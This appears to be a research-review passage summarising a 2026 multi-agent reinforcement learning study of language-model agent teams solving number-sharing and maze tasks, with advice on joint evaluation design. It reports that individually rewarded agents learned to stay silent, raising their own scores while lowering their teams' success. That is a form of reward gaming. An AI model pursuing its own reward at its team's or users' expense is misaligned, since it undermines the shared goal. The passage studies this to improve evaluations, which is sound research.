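In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four agents, all copies of one small language model, to organise themselves without assigned roles or turns. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can message its teammates at any time. The team earns a reward if any agent finds the answer, minus up to a quarter for the amount of text the agents generate.

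In one task, each agent holds a private number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent has to submit the full list in order. If four agents guessed the missing numbers, they would succeed at most about once in 40,000 attempts. Training with the team reward raised success from under 2% to 93%. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, success reached 13%, although the agents could still send messages.

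In those individually rewarded teams, staying silent could help an agent but hurt its team. Late in training, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that did. Ranking the agents by their own success would therefore have favoured the silent ones, even though teams with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams attempting the same problem.

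Changing only the number of agents also changed the result. The weights that gave 93% success with four agents gave about 55% with eight, and every method performed poorly with sixteen. If each number is transferred successfully with probability q, one of N agents collects all the others' numbers with probability q^(N−1). When q is 0.9, that probability is 73% with four agents and 21% with sixteen. The number of possible sets of teammates an agent has heard from also grows, from 8 with four agents to 32,768 with sixteen.

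In the other task, agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms for an exit in one of 27 end rooms. Any agent can find the exit alone, so messages are useful mainly for dividing the search. These are the results with four agents:

| Training | Messages | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team reward | yes | 89.6% |
| Each agent rewarded for its own success | yes | 90.6% |
| Team reward | no | 70.3% |
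| One agent trained alone, then run as four independent copies | no | 80.2% |

The 19-point gap between team-reward agents with and without messages overstates what messages add to a good independent search. The independently trained copies, which also had no messages, did about 10 points better than the silent team. They were already 12 points ahead before reinforcement learning, when both policies had learned only from demonstrations. The silent team often failed when the exit was behind the third door at the first junction, whereas the independent copies spread almost evenly over the three doors.

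The fairer comparison is between the messaging team and the independent copies, which differed by 9.4 points. The difference was significant before correction for multiple comparisons but not after. With six agents, the difference was 7.3 points and remained significant. With sixteen, it was 0 because both methods almost always found the exit.

When tested alone, an agent from the messaging team did 8.3 points worse than an agent trained alone. A researcher who tested only one copy of each policy would therefore have picked the policy trained alone, which did worse in groups of four and six.

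Even for the independent copies, one agent's solo score only roughly predicted how four would do together. One agent succeeded in 38.7% of episodes at the end of training. The formula for independent attempts therefore predicts 86% for four copies, but the measured rate was 80.2%. The two measurements used different mazes and sampling settings, which could account for some of the gap, but a shortfall would also arise if some mazes were harder than others.

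Jha and colleagues trained each type of team only once, so another training run might give a different ranking.

### What a joint evaluation has to vary

The swarm results depended on how many agents there were, where the exit was and whether messages were available, so a single team score is not enough. A joint evaluation should vary each of these, along with the agents' partners and the training seed. It also needs a baseline of independent agents with the same training and the same compute limit, because a larger group can succeed more often without any cooperation.

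Jha and colleagues trained their silent team without messages. To find out whether a team relies on messages, a researcher would have to block them after training, as with agent IDs. Delivering messages from a different episode would be a useful control, because they would have a familiar form but carry no information about the current task.

The researcher should also vary these conditions in combination, since the effect of one can depend on another. For example, messages helped most in mazes where the silent team tended to start down the wrong branch, and a partner from another seed might understand the messages in one kitchen but not in another.
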